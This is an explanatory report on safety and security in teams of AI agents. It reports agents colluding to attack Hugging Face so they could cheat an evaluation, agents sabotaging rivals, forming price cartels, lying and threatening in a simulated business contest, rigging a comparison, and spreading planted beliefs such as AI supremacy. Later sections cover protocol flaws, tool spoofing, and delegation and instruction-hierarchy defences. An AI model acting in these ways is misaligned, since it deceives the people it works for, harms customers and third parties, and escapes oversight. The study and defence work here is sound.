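Selection explains which agents reached the board better than it explains their behavior there. METR's figure of over 90% covers 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. They had already been looking for ways to cheat, but most turned to Hugging Face only after another agent posted a method that worked. So a peer's message changed what they did, though perhaps by showing that the attack could succeed rather than by making it seem acceptable. Nearly all the agents also ran on the same model, so they were likely to respond to the news in similar ways.

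Researchers could separate these explanations by showing the same messages to agents with solvable tasks and varying whether the messages mentioned that others had joined. Neither METR nor OpenAI reports such a test. On the present evidence, selection and shared discoveries explain most of the attack's growth, while deference to other agents clearly mattered in some cases but may not have been necessary.

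In 2025, Hammond and colleagues warned that groups of agents could develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no individual member has. The incident supports the warning about capabilities more than the one about goals. METR believes that the agents together did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. But many of them had wanted to cheat on the test before they found the board, and the group's aim was still to pass it. Anderson expects future groups to have more ambitious goals than their members, because an agent with an ambitious goal has the most reason to recruit others.

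### When agents' tasks conflict

The agents on the message board cooperated when they were supposed to work alone. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, agents fought when they should have talked to each other or asked a person for help.

In an experiment that Anthropic based on behaviour it had seen in real use, three copies of the same Claude model had four hours to rewrite some server software. Each had instructions to use a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Only one version could end up running on the server, so the agents could not all succeed.

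Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised code as another agent's. None had started out hostile, but each took interference as a sign of hostility and responded with sabotage, which gave the others better reason to think it was hostile.

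Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model and recorded how the conflict ended. In a truce, all three agents agreed on a resolution. Other runs ended by force, usually when one agent locked the others out, or by passivity, when all but one gave up. The outcomes varied greatly by model:

- **Mythos 5:** 98% of runs ended in a truce.
- **Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview:** most runs settled within two hours.
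- **Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6:** most runs ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours.

Despite the 98% figure, Mythos 5 agents sometimes fought. In some runs, one agent locked the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating, and that they can take forceful action faster. If the agents had been able to delete data or send payments, a truce an hour later might have come too late to prevent harm.

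A truce also can't satisfy three people whose requests conflict. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest over which language performed best. In one, the agent using Rust, a language known for speed, looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win. The other agents lost and gave up on their users' instructions. In many of the truces in the experiment, agents instead explained the conflict and asked a human to step in, which let the people who gave the instructions decide.

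The same conflict could arise in the purchasing firm if two managers each told a different agent to place the firm's only laptop order, one with supplier A and the other with supplier B. Each agent would see its order cancelled and might conclude that someone was attacking the account. The simplest precaution would be to tell each agent about the other and give both the name of a person who can settle disagreements.

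Agents can also harm people outside the team by colluding. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product. Each was supposed to maximise its own profit, and nobody told them to form a cartel. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Their customers would have paid more as a result.

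Training agents to resist one another can also have side effects. Anderson describes how Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. Making agents less willing to follow their peers could therefore reduce the risk of another Hugging Face incident but worsen conflicts over incompatible tasks.

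### Ideas that spread by persuasion

The Hugging Face incident happened once, under unusual conditions, so it can't show how easily harmful conduct spreads in general. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied such spread under controlled conditions. It defines a "mind virus" as an idea or goal that leads an agent to pass it on to others. The researchers planted the idea in one agent, so the experiment began with something like an attacker. After that, the idea could spread only if the agent persuaded others to adopt it.

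In the main experiment, six agents worked on a shared programming project. One had instructions to promote either a benign belief, such as a love of whales, or a harmful one, such as the view that AI should dominate humans. To find persuasive instructions, the researchers had another model rewrite them over many generations and kept the versions that spread best. They counted an agent as converted only if its memory file clearly promoted the belief at the end.

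The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Benign beliefs spread much more widely. Converted Gemini agents often discussed how to convert or "purge" the remaining agents, but rarely did anything seriously harmful. In one of 20 trials, they began to probe the cloud system they were running on.

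The team's structure also affected how far the belief spread. Far fewer agents adopted it when the first agent could reach the rest of the team only through one colleague, usually because that colleague did not pass it on successfully.

A second experiment tested whether an idea could spread further. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their context, so an idea survived only if they had written it into their files. Some ideas lasted for ten meetings, but their content often changed. A message about the rights of AI systems became a vaguer promise to treat other minds as real, and one about American dominance became a remark about the computers the agents were running on. These weaker versions spread just as well as the originals.

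Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune to them. They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. OpenAI's tests after the incident also suggest that instructions can make a large difference. Running agents on ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the task more than 100-fold. That test measured how individual agents behave, not how conduct spreads between them, but it suggests that ordinary deployments are safer than the July evaluation.

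The mind-virus results offer limited reassurance for two reasons. First, the harmful beliefs in the experiment were unrelated to the agents' work, so adopting one meant abandoning the task, whereas the harmful conduct on the message board seemed to offer a way to finish the task. A warning about strange ideologies might not help an agent resist a useful tip from another agent. Second, agents from more capable model families were generally harder to convert in the experiment, but the Hugging Face attack involved highly capable models. Anderson suggests that researchers may find it hard to invent ideas that spread as realistically as those that emerge in a real group of agents.

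An agent might also influence others without stating an idea. Earlier research on subliminal learning found that one model can pass a trait to another through training data that never mentions the trait. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied whether something similar can happen through messages alone. According to *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), they showed that prompts with such hidden associations can cause biases to spread from agent to agent. Neither the sender nor the receiver needs to notice. Anderson considers this kind of spread much harder to monitor because a filter that looks for suspicious statements would find little.

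The Hugging Face incident doesn't appear to involve hidden associations. The agents openly discussed cheating, assigned one another work and explained why they were joining, so the accounts by METR and OpenAI make sense without them. The two studies describe different risks, and the mind-virus experiments match the incident more closely because the influence was in plain text, which people or other software could have read.

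### Can a group behave worse than its members?

A team of AI agents may behave badly even if each agent behaves well on its own. Shen and colleagues compared organisations of agents with a single agent running on the same model, and Anderson reports that the organisations often behaved less ethically. This is consistent with the Hugging Face incident, in which agents recognised that the attack was wrong but treated their peers' participation or approval as a reason to continue. But we can't tell from the incident how much worse the agents behaved because they were in a group, since there was no comparison group of agents with the same tasks, budgets and information but no contact with one another.

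Pressure to conform could make a group of agents behave worse than its members would alone. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) studied populations of agents that each gave acceptable answers when tested individually. If enough stubborn agents argued for a harmful position, the population passed a tipping point and most of the others adopted it. They kept the position after the stubborn agents left because they were now surrounded by others that agreed. Removing the agents that introduced a harmful position may therefore not reverse its spread.

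Participation on the message board jumped from 20% to over 90% just after an agent shared a working method of attack. The jump looks like such a tipping point, but agents may have responded to the method rather than to the number of others already using it. The end of the attack also does not show whether the group would have carried on without its leaders, because the main organisers and many of their followers stopped running at the same time.

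Tests of single agents can miss conformity and the effects of shared discoveries. Yet as of August 2026, Anderson had found almost no tests of groups in the safety reports that developers publish with new models. The exceptions were Vending Bench Arena and some basic tests of multi-agent capabilities in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.

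## How can messages between agents be secured?

In one version of the purchasing team's laptop order, an intruder on the server that relayed the team's messages replaced the supplier's bank account number. The orchestrator paid a thief because the altered message still arrived under the analyst's name.

Gong and colleagues' experiments with wrong drafts suggest that agents can accept such a change even when they have the evidence to check it. The orchestrator would probably do worse, because it has no second source for the account number. An intruder can also use official-sounding wording, which made false claims spread much further in Xie and colleagues' tests.

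### Encryption, signatures and certificates

Securing a message can mean four different things:

- **Secrecy:** outsiders can't read the message.
- **Proof of sender:** the recipient can tell who wrote it.
- **Integrity:** the recipient can tell whether anyone has changed it.
- **Protection against replay:** nobody can make the recipient act twice by sending it a copy of an old message.

A message can have some of these protections without the others. For example, a thief who can't read an encrypted payment order might still profit from recording it and sending it again.

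Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Two agents that have never met can agree on a shared key over an open network by exchanging numbers that let both of them, but not an eavesdropper, calculate the key. Modern encryption also adds a check value that exposes changes made by anyone without the key. But anyone with the shared key can write a valid message, so the key alone can't prove to an outsider which of them wrote it.

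A digital signature can, because it uses a pair of keys. The sender keeps one secret and publishes the other. The sender's software first reduces the message to a digest, a number that changes completely if even one character of the message changes. In a simplified version of RSA, a widely used method, the software then calculates

signature = digestᵈ mod *n*

where *d* is the secret key and "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. The recipient knows *n* and a public number *e*, and checks that

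signatureᵉ mod *n* = digest

With *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, a message with digest 4 gets the signature 4⁷ mod 33 = 16. The recipient calculates 16³ mod 33 = 4, which matches the digest. If someone changes the message so that its digest becomes 5, the check fails. To sign the new version, they would need the secret *d* = 7, which they could work out here by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real keys commonly use an *n* of more than 600 digits, which nobody can factor today.

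The recipient also has to know whose public key it is using. An organisation called a certificate authority can issue a certificate, which is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular name, such as a company's web domain. The certificate doesn't show that the company is honest, and a fraudster can get a genuine certificate for a domain with a similar name.

Transport Layer Security (TLS), which protects most websites, combines these tools. Usually only the server presents a certificate, and the client then identifies itself by other means, such as a password or an access token. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) points out that an attacker can steal and reuse such a token. It recommends mutual TLS, in which both agents present certificates.

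### An exchange under A2A

More than 150 organisations support A2A, the protocol for messages between agents, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that version 1.0, the first stable specification, came out in March 2026.

Suppose the orchestrator wants a formal quote from a supplier's sales agent. Under the A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the exchange has four steps:

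1. **Finding the agent.** The orchestrator downloads the sales agent's card, a file that lists its name, skills, network address and accepted ways of logging in. The card has a fixed place on the supplier's domain, but the orchestrator can also get it from a registry or have its location set in advance. If the card is signed, the orchestrator can check the signature.
2. **Authenticating.** The orchestrator opens an encrypted connection and checks the supplier's certificate. With every request, it sends a credential of a type that the card lists, such as an access token, which it has to obtain beforehand by some means outside A2A.
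3. **Sending the task.** The orchestrator sends its request for 200 laptops with a three-year warranty, along with a message number. The sales agent either answers directly or opens a task, which gets its own number and belongs to a numbered conversation.
4. **Receiving the result.** By default, the orchestrator waits until the task ends or the sales agent needs something from it. For longer jobs, it can check back later, keep a stream of updates open or give the sales agent a web address for notifications. The finished task contains the quote.

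Anyone who learns the notification address could send a false notification, so the orchestrator must check that each notification belongs to a task it expects. It should also verify the notification's source.

The sales agent can also pause a task to ask for further permission. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) quotes a newer draft of the specification, which adds that this pause does not by itself authorise anything.

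The protections in version 1.0 vary in how binding they are:

| Protection | Status in version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Encrypted connections in real deployments | Required |
| Server checks the client's credential on every request | Required |
| Client checks the server's certificate | Recommended |
| Agent signs its card | Optional |
| Client checks a card's signature before trusting it | Recommended |
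| Agent detects duplicate messages | Optional |
| Agents sign messages and results | Not defined |

The weak rule on duplicates could be expensive. If the connection drops just after the orchestrator orders 200 laptops, the orchestrator may send the order again. The sales agent is allowed to use the message number to recognise the duplicate but isn't required to, so the firm could end up with 400 laptops.

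A forged card can do harm before the conversation starts. AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide to a framework for building agent teams, explains that someone who alters a card can send the client to a different server, remove a login requirement or advertise false abilities. In AG2, developers must turn on signing and checking separately. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A's own software kits include tools for both, so developers mostly just need to use them.

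Checking a signature also requires a key from a trustworthy source. A2A lets a signature include an address where the client can download the public key. A forger could therefore sign a false card with its own key, give the address of that key, and pass the check. Clients can prevent this by keeping their own list of trusted keys, which the specification permits but does not require.

### How MCP differs

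MCP connects an agent to tools, such as a database or a payment service, rather than to other agents. The software around the model connects to an MCP server, gets a list of its tools and calls them with defined inputs. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP servers as subordinates that the agent's own application controls. An A2A agent is an independent peer that hides its reasoning, tools and memory.

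MCP is also still changing. The November 2025 revision added support for server identity and long-running operations, and by mid-2026 its developers were reviewing a release candidate for another major revision.

With MCP, an agent can have a secure connection and still call the wrong tool. Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, connected a client to a legitimate payment server and an attacker's server, which both offered a payment tool with the same name. The client used one of three rules to choose between them:

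- **First match:** the client used the attacker's tool in all 100 trials if the attacker's server came first in the list, and in none if it came second.
- **Best description:** the client used the attacker's tool in all 100 trials if only its description contained reassuring details.
- **Random choice between identical descriptions:** the client used the attacker's tool in 52 of 100 trials.

These results follow almost entirely from the rules, so they don't measure how often real clients choose the wrong server. But they show why encryption isn't enough, since it would have protected the connection to the attacker just as well. An operator can avoid the problem by tying each approved tool to a specific server.

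### When a relay changes the order

Suppose agent A asks agent B to have agent C order 100 units, and B changes the number to 1,000. The connections from A to B and from B to C are both encrypted, but B has to decrypt A's message to read it, and then encrypts a new message for C. Both connections work as intended, so C can confirm that the message came from B and wasn't changed in transit, but C can't see what A originally wrote.

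To prevent this, A can sign the order itself, and B can forward the signed original along with its own message. A's signature needs to cover more than the quantity:

| What A's signature covers | What B could do if A left it out |
|---|---|
| Content (order 100 units) | Change the quantity to 1,000 |
| Recipient (C) | Give the order to another agent too, which would order 100 more |
| Task number | Use the order for a different job and charge it to the wrong budget |
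| One-time number | Deliver the order twice, so that C orders 200 |
| Expiry time | Hold the order back and deliver it months later |

C checks the signature using A's public key, which it must not simply accept from B. It then confirms that it is the named recipient, that the task number is right, that the order hasn't expired and that it hasn't seen the one-time number before. C can delete each one-time number once the order expires, because it would then reject any copy as expired.

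If B changes 100 to 1,000, the digest changes and the signature no longer matches. B can't sign a replacement in A's name without A's secret key. But C has to reject unsigned orders, or B could remove the signature. B could also fail to deliver the order. A would notice if it expected a signed receipt from C that repeated the quantity and the one-time number. The receipt would also stop B from lying to A about how much C had ordered.

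Language models make it harder to keep a signature valid because they often reword what they pass on, and a signature matches only the exact original. Ordinary software can also break a signature, for instance by rearranging a message's fields. A2A avoids this for agent cards by putting the fields in a standard order before signing. For messages, Budzyn and colleagues propose a signed envelope in a fixed binary format, which each agent forwards unchanged.

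B could still forward the envelope with a note that A has since raised the quantity to 1,000. If C's model reads both, it might act on the note. Ordinary code should therefore take the quantity from the signed order and prevent the model from ordering more.

#### What a valid signature cannot reveal

A's signature proves that A's key signed an order for 100 units, but not that anyone needs them. A may have misread a spreadsheet or followed a hidden instruction on a website. Its software would still sign the order, and all of C's checks would succeed. The same would happen if someone stole A's key. The signature is still useful in an investigation because it shows that B did not change the order.

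Budzyn and colleagues also suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove that a message obeys a rule without revealing the message. If the rule limits orders to 500 units, for example, B could not produce a valid proof for an order of 1,000, but it could for an order of 400, even though A asked for only 100. Budzyn and colleagues acknowledge that a made-up or malicious result also passes if it fits the rule.

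### Eleven flaws in A2A

In September 2026, Lotfi and colleagues reported 11 flaws in A2A 1.0 that remain even if everyone follows every rule and uses every optional protection, including signed cards. They used Claude models to break the specification into 929 statements, and from these built a map of 37 states that an exchange can be in and 76 ways to move between them. The models then looked for sequences of permitted steps that would defeat one of A2A's security goals, and produced 17 candidates. Three of the researchers checked the candidates by hand and confirmed 11.

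| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Finding an agent | Nobody verifies the skills an agent claims. The rules leave a gap over which signing keys to trust. |
| Starting a task | One client can enter another client's conversation. |
| Carrying out the task | Updates can continue after a client loses access. Results sent in pieces lack a full integrity check. Simultaneous requests can get around a check. Agents can send updates to an unverified address. |
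| Pausing the task | A request for permission can obtain too much access. The identity of the original requester gets lost. Agents can end up waiting for one another in a circle. Paused tasks have no time limit. |

Eight of the flaws threaten secrecy, five threaten integrity and three could stop the service from working. Some do more than one of these.

The signature on an agent's card proves who published the card, but not that the agent can do what the card claims. An agent could advertise expertise in tax, receive a firm's confidential accounts, keep a copy and return invented figures without breaking any A2A rule. Lotfi and colleagues propose that an independent party sign a statement confirming each sensitive skill.

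The conversation flaw arises because A2A ties each task to the client that started it but gives conversations no owner. A rival buyer with its own login at the supplier could start a task in the purchasing firm's conversation if it learned the conversation's number. It could then receive an answer that draws on the firm's earlier messages, or add false statements that affect the answers the firm later receives. The number is hard to guess if the supplier uses long random ones.

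Authentication works hop by hop, so each agent can identify only the agent that called it directly. Suppose a user's request passes through A and B to C, and C needs permission to use an outside service. C's request for permission goes back through B and A, and the user sees it as coming from A. If the user then sends a credential back through the same agents, B can keep it and reuse it. A2A recommends sending credentials directly to the agent that needs them, but the protocol doesn't identify that agent to the user. A signed record of who delegated what to whom, discussed in the next section, could supply this information.

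Lotfi and colleagues tested these three flaws with formal models, which are simplified versions of a system that software can search for sequences of events that break a rule. Each flaw appeared with A2A's existing protections and disappeared with the proposed fix. This is good evidence that the specification permits the attacks. But the researchers did not attack any running system, so their results can't show how many real deployments are vulnerable.

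A2A's designers left many decisions about access to whoever builds each agent, and Lotfi and colleagues count the resulting gaps as flaws in the protocol. That is debatable for access to conversations, because a careful supplier can record who owns each conversation and refuse everyone else. It is more convincing for lost identities, because every agent in the chain has to pass on the same evidence, so no company can fix the problem alone.

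Lotfi and colleagues reported the conversation and identity flaws to A2A's maintainers and proposed fixes. The protocol's steering committee is working with them on changes to the specification. A full run of the analysis cost about $41 in model fees, so attackers could afford a similar search.

### What has been built and tested

In February 2026, Anbiaee and colleagues compared MCP and A2A with two other protocols, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). Agora lets agents negotiate how they will communicate, partly in ordinary language. ANP gives each agent an identifier, and the agent can use a cryptographic key to prove that the identifier is its own.

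The researchers rated 12 risks for each protocol by multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 3. A product of 6 or 9 counted as high risk, 3 or 4 as medium, and 1 or 2 as low. ANP did best when agents first join a network, because its identifiers make impersonation difficult. While agents are working, MCP and Agora had a high overall risk and A2A a moderate one. All four protocols had medium to high risk during updates.

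Apart from the test with two payment servers, these results rest on the researchers' reading of the protocols, not on attacks or real incidents. A small change in judgement can also change a risk's category. A risk with likelihood 2 and impact 2 scores 4, which is medium, but raising either number to 3 makes it high. The comparison also treated A2A's cards as unsigned. Version 1.0 supports signatures, but they help only if agents sign their cards and clients check them.

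Budzyn and colleagues at the telecoms company Orange in Poland published a more ambitious design in October 2026. It combines mutual TLS, signed envelopes and zero-knowledge proofs with a shared ledger of agents' identities and a monitoring system that scores their behaviour. Several of these parts exist separately, but the team calls its study "primarily theoretical" and did not build or measure the combined system.

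They expect several practical problems. Agents could check zero-knowledge proofs in milliseconds, but producing them might take too long. Each agent would add its own proof to the envelope, so messages would grow with every handoff. And after the system revoked a compromised agent's credentials, the agent might still be able to connect briefly while the ledger updated.

The design also prepares for quantum computers, which could one day break the methods that most systems now use for signatures and key exchange. Signatures made with ML-DSA, one of the replacements, take up 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common current method. Replacing key exchange is more urgent, because someone could record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, while a forged signature on a laptop order is useful only if the forger can make it in time. Budzyn and colleagues recommend combining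 an old and a new method of key exchange, so that messages stay secret as long as either one remains unbroken.

A company can already use encrypted connections, mutual TLS and signed cards. To protect an order that passes through several agents, it would also have to add signed messages itself, for example through A2A extensions, and get its partners to do the same.

### Secret messages and audits

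If A encrypts its order so that only C can read it, B can't read the order or change it unnoticed. But the firm's security staff and filters that look for hostile instructions can't read it in transit either. METR could reconstruct how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face largely because it could read their messages.

Within one company, this conflict is fairly easy to resolve. A language model has to receive messages as readable text, so the software around it can save a copy after decrypting them. Budzyn and colleagues point to AgentSight, a tool that captures an agent's encrypted traffic on the computer where the agent runs and links it to what the agent then does. The conflict is harder to resolve when agents from several companies share a conversation and no company should control the whole record.

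To send an encrypted message to a group, the sender usually encrypts it once with a fresh key, then encrypts that key separately for each member. Messaging Layer Security, an internet standard from 2023, manages keys more efficiently in large groups. It also changes them when an agent leaves, so that the agent can't read later messages. Members still need to sign their messages, since any of them could otherwise use the group's key to impersonate another.

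The group could keep a record in several ways:

- **Adding an auditor:** an auditor joins the group and can read every message, but can't sign for anyone else. This is the simplest option, but a break-in at the auditor would expose everything.
- **Splitting a key:** the group stores its messages in an encrypted archive and divides the key among, say, two companies and an outside auditor, so that any two of them can open it together. No single party can read the archive alone.
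- **Recording only digests:** a shared log stores the digest of each message, and each entry also includes the digest of the entry before it. Members keep the messages themselves. In a dispute, a member can reveal a message and anyone can check it against the log.

In a log of digests, changing an old entry requires changing every later one, so tampering is easy to detect if several companies keep copies. But a member could still lose an embarrassing message or refuse to reveal it. An outsider could also discover a short message, such as "approved", by calculating the digests of likely texts until one matched. Adding a long random number to each message before calculating its digest prevents such guessing.

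Only an auditor that reads messages as they arrive could help stop an attack in progress. The other two methods protect secrets better but are useful mainly for investigating an attack afterwards. All three miss anything that agents send by another route. The agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated through a message board they had created, so a log of approved channels would not have included their messages.

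## How can authority be passed from agent to agent without growing?

A signed order shows who sent it, but not whether the sender had permission to place it. In a team, that permission usually comes from a person. The purchasing manager lets the orchestrator spend the firm's money, and the orchestrator may let another agent spend part of it. Delegation means handing over a task together with some of the authority needed to do it. It becomes dangerous when an agent later in the chain can do more than the person who first gave permission intended.

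### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its wide permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The programmer Norm Hardy described an early case in 1988. A compiler, which translates code into a form that computers can run, had permission to write to the folder that held a company's billing records. It also let users choose a file for its debugging notes. One user entered the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The user lacked permission to change that file, but the computer checked only the compiler's permissions.

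Supplier C's hidden line affected the purchasing team in a similar way. Neither supplier C nor the researcher could spend the firm's money, but the orchestrator could, and the line led it to place an order. Knowing the sender would not have prevented this, because the researcher really did send the message and the orchestrator really did make the payment.

One remedy is to require each request to carry proof of its authority. If the compiler had had to use the user's permission to write the user's notes, the computer would have blocked it from changing the billing file. In the purchasing team, the researcher would have proof that it may look up prices, but not that it may approve suppliers.

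### A permit that can only shrink

Such a proof can take the form of a delegation token, a digital permit that an agent can narrow before passing it on. (It has nothing to do with the word fragments that language models process.)

Suppose the purchasing manager lets the orchestrator spend up to $200 on office supplies until 18:00. The orchestrator asks a buying agent to get printer paper from supplier B and passes on $80 of that authority. The token grows by one signed link at each step:

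| Link | Signed by | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager | The orchestrator may spend up to $200 on office supplies until 18:00 and may delegate once. |
| 2 | Orchestrator | The buying agent may spend up to $80, on printer paper from supplier B only. |
| 3 | Buying agent | A receipt: it spent $74, and the order confirmation has this digest. |

The payment service is the final checker. Before it pays, it goes through the first two links:

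1. It checks the signature on link 1 with the manager's public key, which it must have from a source it trusts.
2. It checks that the orchestrator, which link 1 names, signed link 2.
3. It checks that the chain has no more delegations than the manager allowed.
4. It applies every limit in the chain. The order must cost no more than $200 and no more than $80, come from supplier B, and arrive before 18:00.

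The buying agent gains nothing by adding a link that allows $500, because the $80 limit still applies. Its other option is to remove link 2 and use the manager's $200 limit. Macaroons, a type of token that researchers introduced in 2014, prevent this with a chain of codes:

code 1 = *f*(secret, "up to $200 until 18:00")

code 2 = *f*(code 1, "up to $80, supplier B only")

The function *f* is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The orchestrator gives the buying agent the text of both limits but only the second code. The buying agent can add a third limit by calculating another code, but it can't remove the second limit because it can't work back to the first code. The payment service knows the secret and repeats the calculation to check the result.

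Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, points out that everyone who can check a macaroon knows the secret and so could forge one. A newer format called Biscuit uses digital signatures instead, so the checker needs only a public key. Each link names a fresh public key, and only the matching secret key can sign the next link. The orchestrator gives the buying agent the key for adding link 3 but not the one that signed link 2, so the buying agent can add a link but can't replace an earlier one.

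### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), published in March 2026, builds on Biscuit. It adds agent identities and rules for sending tokens with MCP calls, A2A tasks and ordinary web requests. A long-lived agent has a name tied to its owner's web domain. A subagent that runs for only a few minutes can use its public key as its name, so nobody has to register it. Every delegation must state its purpose, and by default a chain can contain at most three delegations. If a delegation would widen an earlier limit, the checker rejects the whole token.

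The protocol adds very little time. Checking a chain of five delegations took less than a millisecond, and each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes. Prakash also had an orchestrator running on Gemini 2.5 Flash delegate a task to a specialist ten times. The job took 2,749 milliseconds on average, of which AIP accounted for 2.35, or 0.086%. These tests ran on a single computer, so they don't include real network delays.

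Prakash then tried six kinds of attack, 100 times each, against AIP and against an ordinary signed token:

| Attack | AIP | Ordinary signed token |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool that the token doesn't cover | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegating more often than allowed | Rejected | Accepted |
| Using an expired token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Presenting a token signed with the wrong key | Rejected | Rejected |
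| Altering the token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Leaving the purpose blank | Rejected | Accepted |

AIP stopped all 600 attempts, but each attack broke a rule that the software was written to enforce, and repeating each one 100 times adds little evidence. The results show that the software enforces its rules, but they don't show that it would stop an inventive attacker. Requiring a stated purpose is also weak protection, since an attacker can make one up.

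AIP cannot cap total spending by itself, because each limit is a ceiling written into one token and the checker does not keep a running total. The orchestrator could give each of three buying agents an $80 limit, which would allow $240 of spending under a $200 authorisation. One buying agent could also use its token twice. To prevent overspending, the payment service has to add up everything spent under the manager's original link.

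Someone who steals a token may be able to use it until it expires. AIP keeps that period short, usually under an hour, instead of providing a full system for cancelling tokens. A receipt is only a claim by the agent that did the work, unless another party checks and signs it.

AIP's most important limitation is that it cannot stop an agent from misusing authority it has. The laptop order from supplier C was within the orchestrator's spending limit, so it would pass every check if the token did not restrict suppliers. The manager could prevent this by listing the approved suppliers in link 1. A token therefore protects against a confused deputy only as far as its limits describe what the person wanted.

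### Work on standards

Companies can use these tokens with each other only if they accept the same kind. For optional access control, MCP has adopted OAuth 2.1, the latest version of a common system for giving one program limited access to another. OAuth can identify the program that calls a tool, but Prakash notes that its tokens contain no record of earlier delegations and that only a central server can narrow them. Many operators don't use even this protection. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic in which none of about 2,000 MCP servers checked who was calling.

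Several groups have submitted proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The table gives Prakash's March 2026 assessment of five of these proposals.

| Proposal | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS | A model that combines existing identity systems | The section on authorisation contained only a note to write it |
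| WIMSE for AI agents | A credential that links an agent to its owner | Delegation through several agents |
| Agentic JWT | Signed tokens with details about the agent | A way for the holder to narrow a token |
| SCIM for agents | A way to manage agents' accounts from creation to removal | Control over what agents do while working |
| Transaction Tokens for Agents | A record of the original requester as a request moves between services | Narrowing, and use between organisations |

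The last proposal addresses one of the flaws Lotfi and colleagues found in A2A, which is that the original requester's identity gets lost as a request passes between agents. But it works only among services that share an authority, and the flaw matters most when agents belong to different companies.

All five were Internet-Drafts, working documents with no official standing. A draft expires after six months unless someone renews it, so the versions from early 2026 have since lapsed or been replaced. Prakash also had a stake in the comparison and chose its seven criteria, all of which only AIP met.

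The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published more general guidance on "zero trust" in 2020. It says that a program should have to prove its identity repeatedly, even inside the network, and should receive only the permissions it needs. The guidance predates teams of language-model agents, but a token that grants few permissions and expires within the hour follows the same principle.

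### When does a message count as an instruction?

Tokens control what an agent can do with its tools. Which messages it treats as instructions partly determines whether it tries to do something harmful, and AI developers publish rules about this for their own models.

Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude gives weight to instructions from its principals: Anthropic, the operator (the business that deploys Claude) and the user. It treats everything else in its context, including documents, search results and tool outputs, as information. If an email contains an instruction, Claude should take that fact into account but not simply obey the instruction.

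The same division applies between agents, and it depends on an agent's role rather than on whether it is a person or a program:

| Message | How Claude should treat it |
|---|---|
| From an orchestrator to its subagent | As an instruction from an operator or user |
| From a subagent back to its orchestrator | As information |
| From an agent that represents someone else | With courtesy, but with no duty to obey |

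So when the orchestrator asks the researcher to look up prices, the researcher should do it. When the researcher's summary contains "order today", the orchestrator should treat this as a fact about the summary, not as an instruction. The rule would stop the orchestrator from obeying supplier C's command, but not from believing that supplier C is pre-approved. Claims of that kind, presented as company policy, spread through nearly every team in Xie and colleagues' tests.

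The constitution also contains a version of the rule that authority can shrink but not grow. An operator can give users as much authority as it has, but no more. If a user's message includes text that supposedly comes from the operator, Claude should be wary of any request in it for fewer restrictions but can readily accept a request for more caution.

This protection is weaker between an orchestrator and its subagents. A subagent sees instructions from its operator or user, but those roles don't show how much authority the orchestrator received. If the manager allowed $200 and a hijacked orchestrator tells the buying agent that the limit is $2,000, the buying agent can't tell that the limit was changed. A delegation token would contain the manager's original limit. Anthropic expects to publish more detailed guidance for systems with several models.

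OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions in a "chain of command". According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the first version put the platform's rules at the top, followed by the developer, the user and tools. Models were also to treat instructions inside quoted text and tool outputs as information by default. A subagent's report that reaches the orchestrator as tool output would therefore have no authority of its own, much as under Anthropic's rules.

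The companies intend their models to follow these rules, but the models do not always do so. OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 version that the models in its products did not yet fully reflect the document.

Developers' tools do not always narrow authority either. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes the trial version of a feature that lets a model create its own subagents, which share the tools available to the original request. Subagents can create further subagents, and OpenAI sets no fixed limit on the number of levels. If the orchestrator can make payments, a subagent that only needs to read a web page may be able to make them too. A developer can avoid this by leaving the payment tool out of the request and having separate software handle orders.

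### Does more trust mean more exposure?

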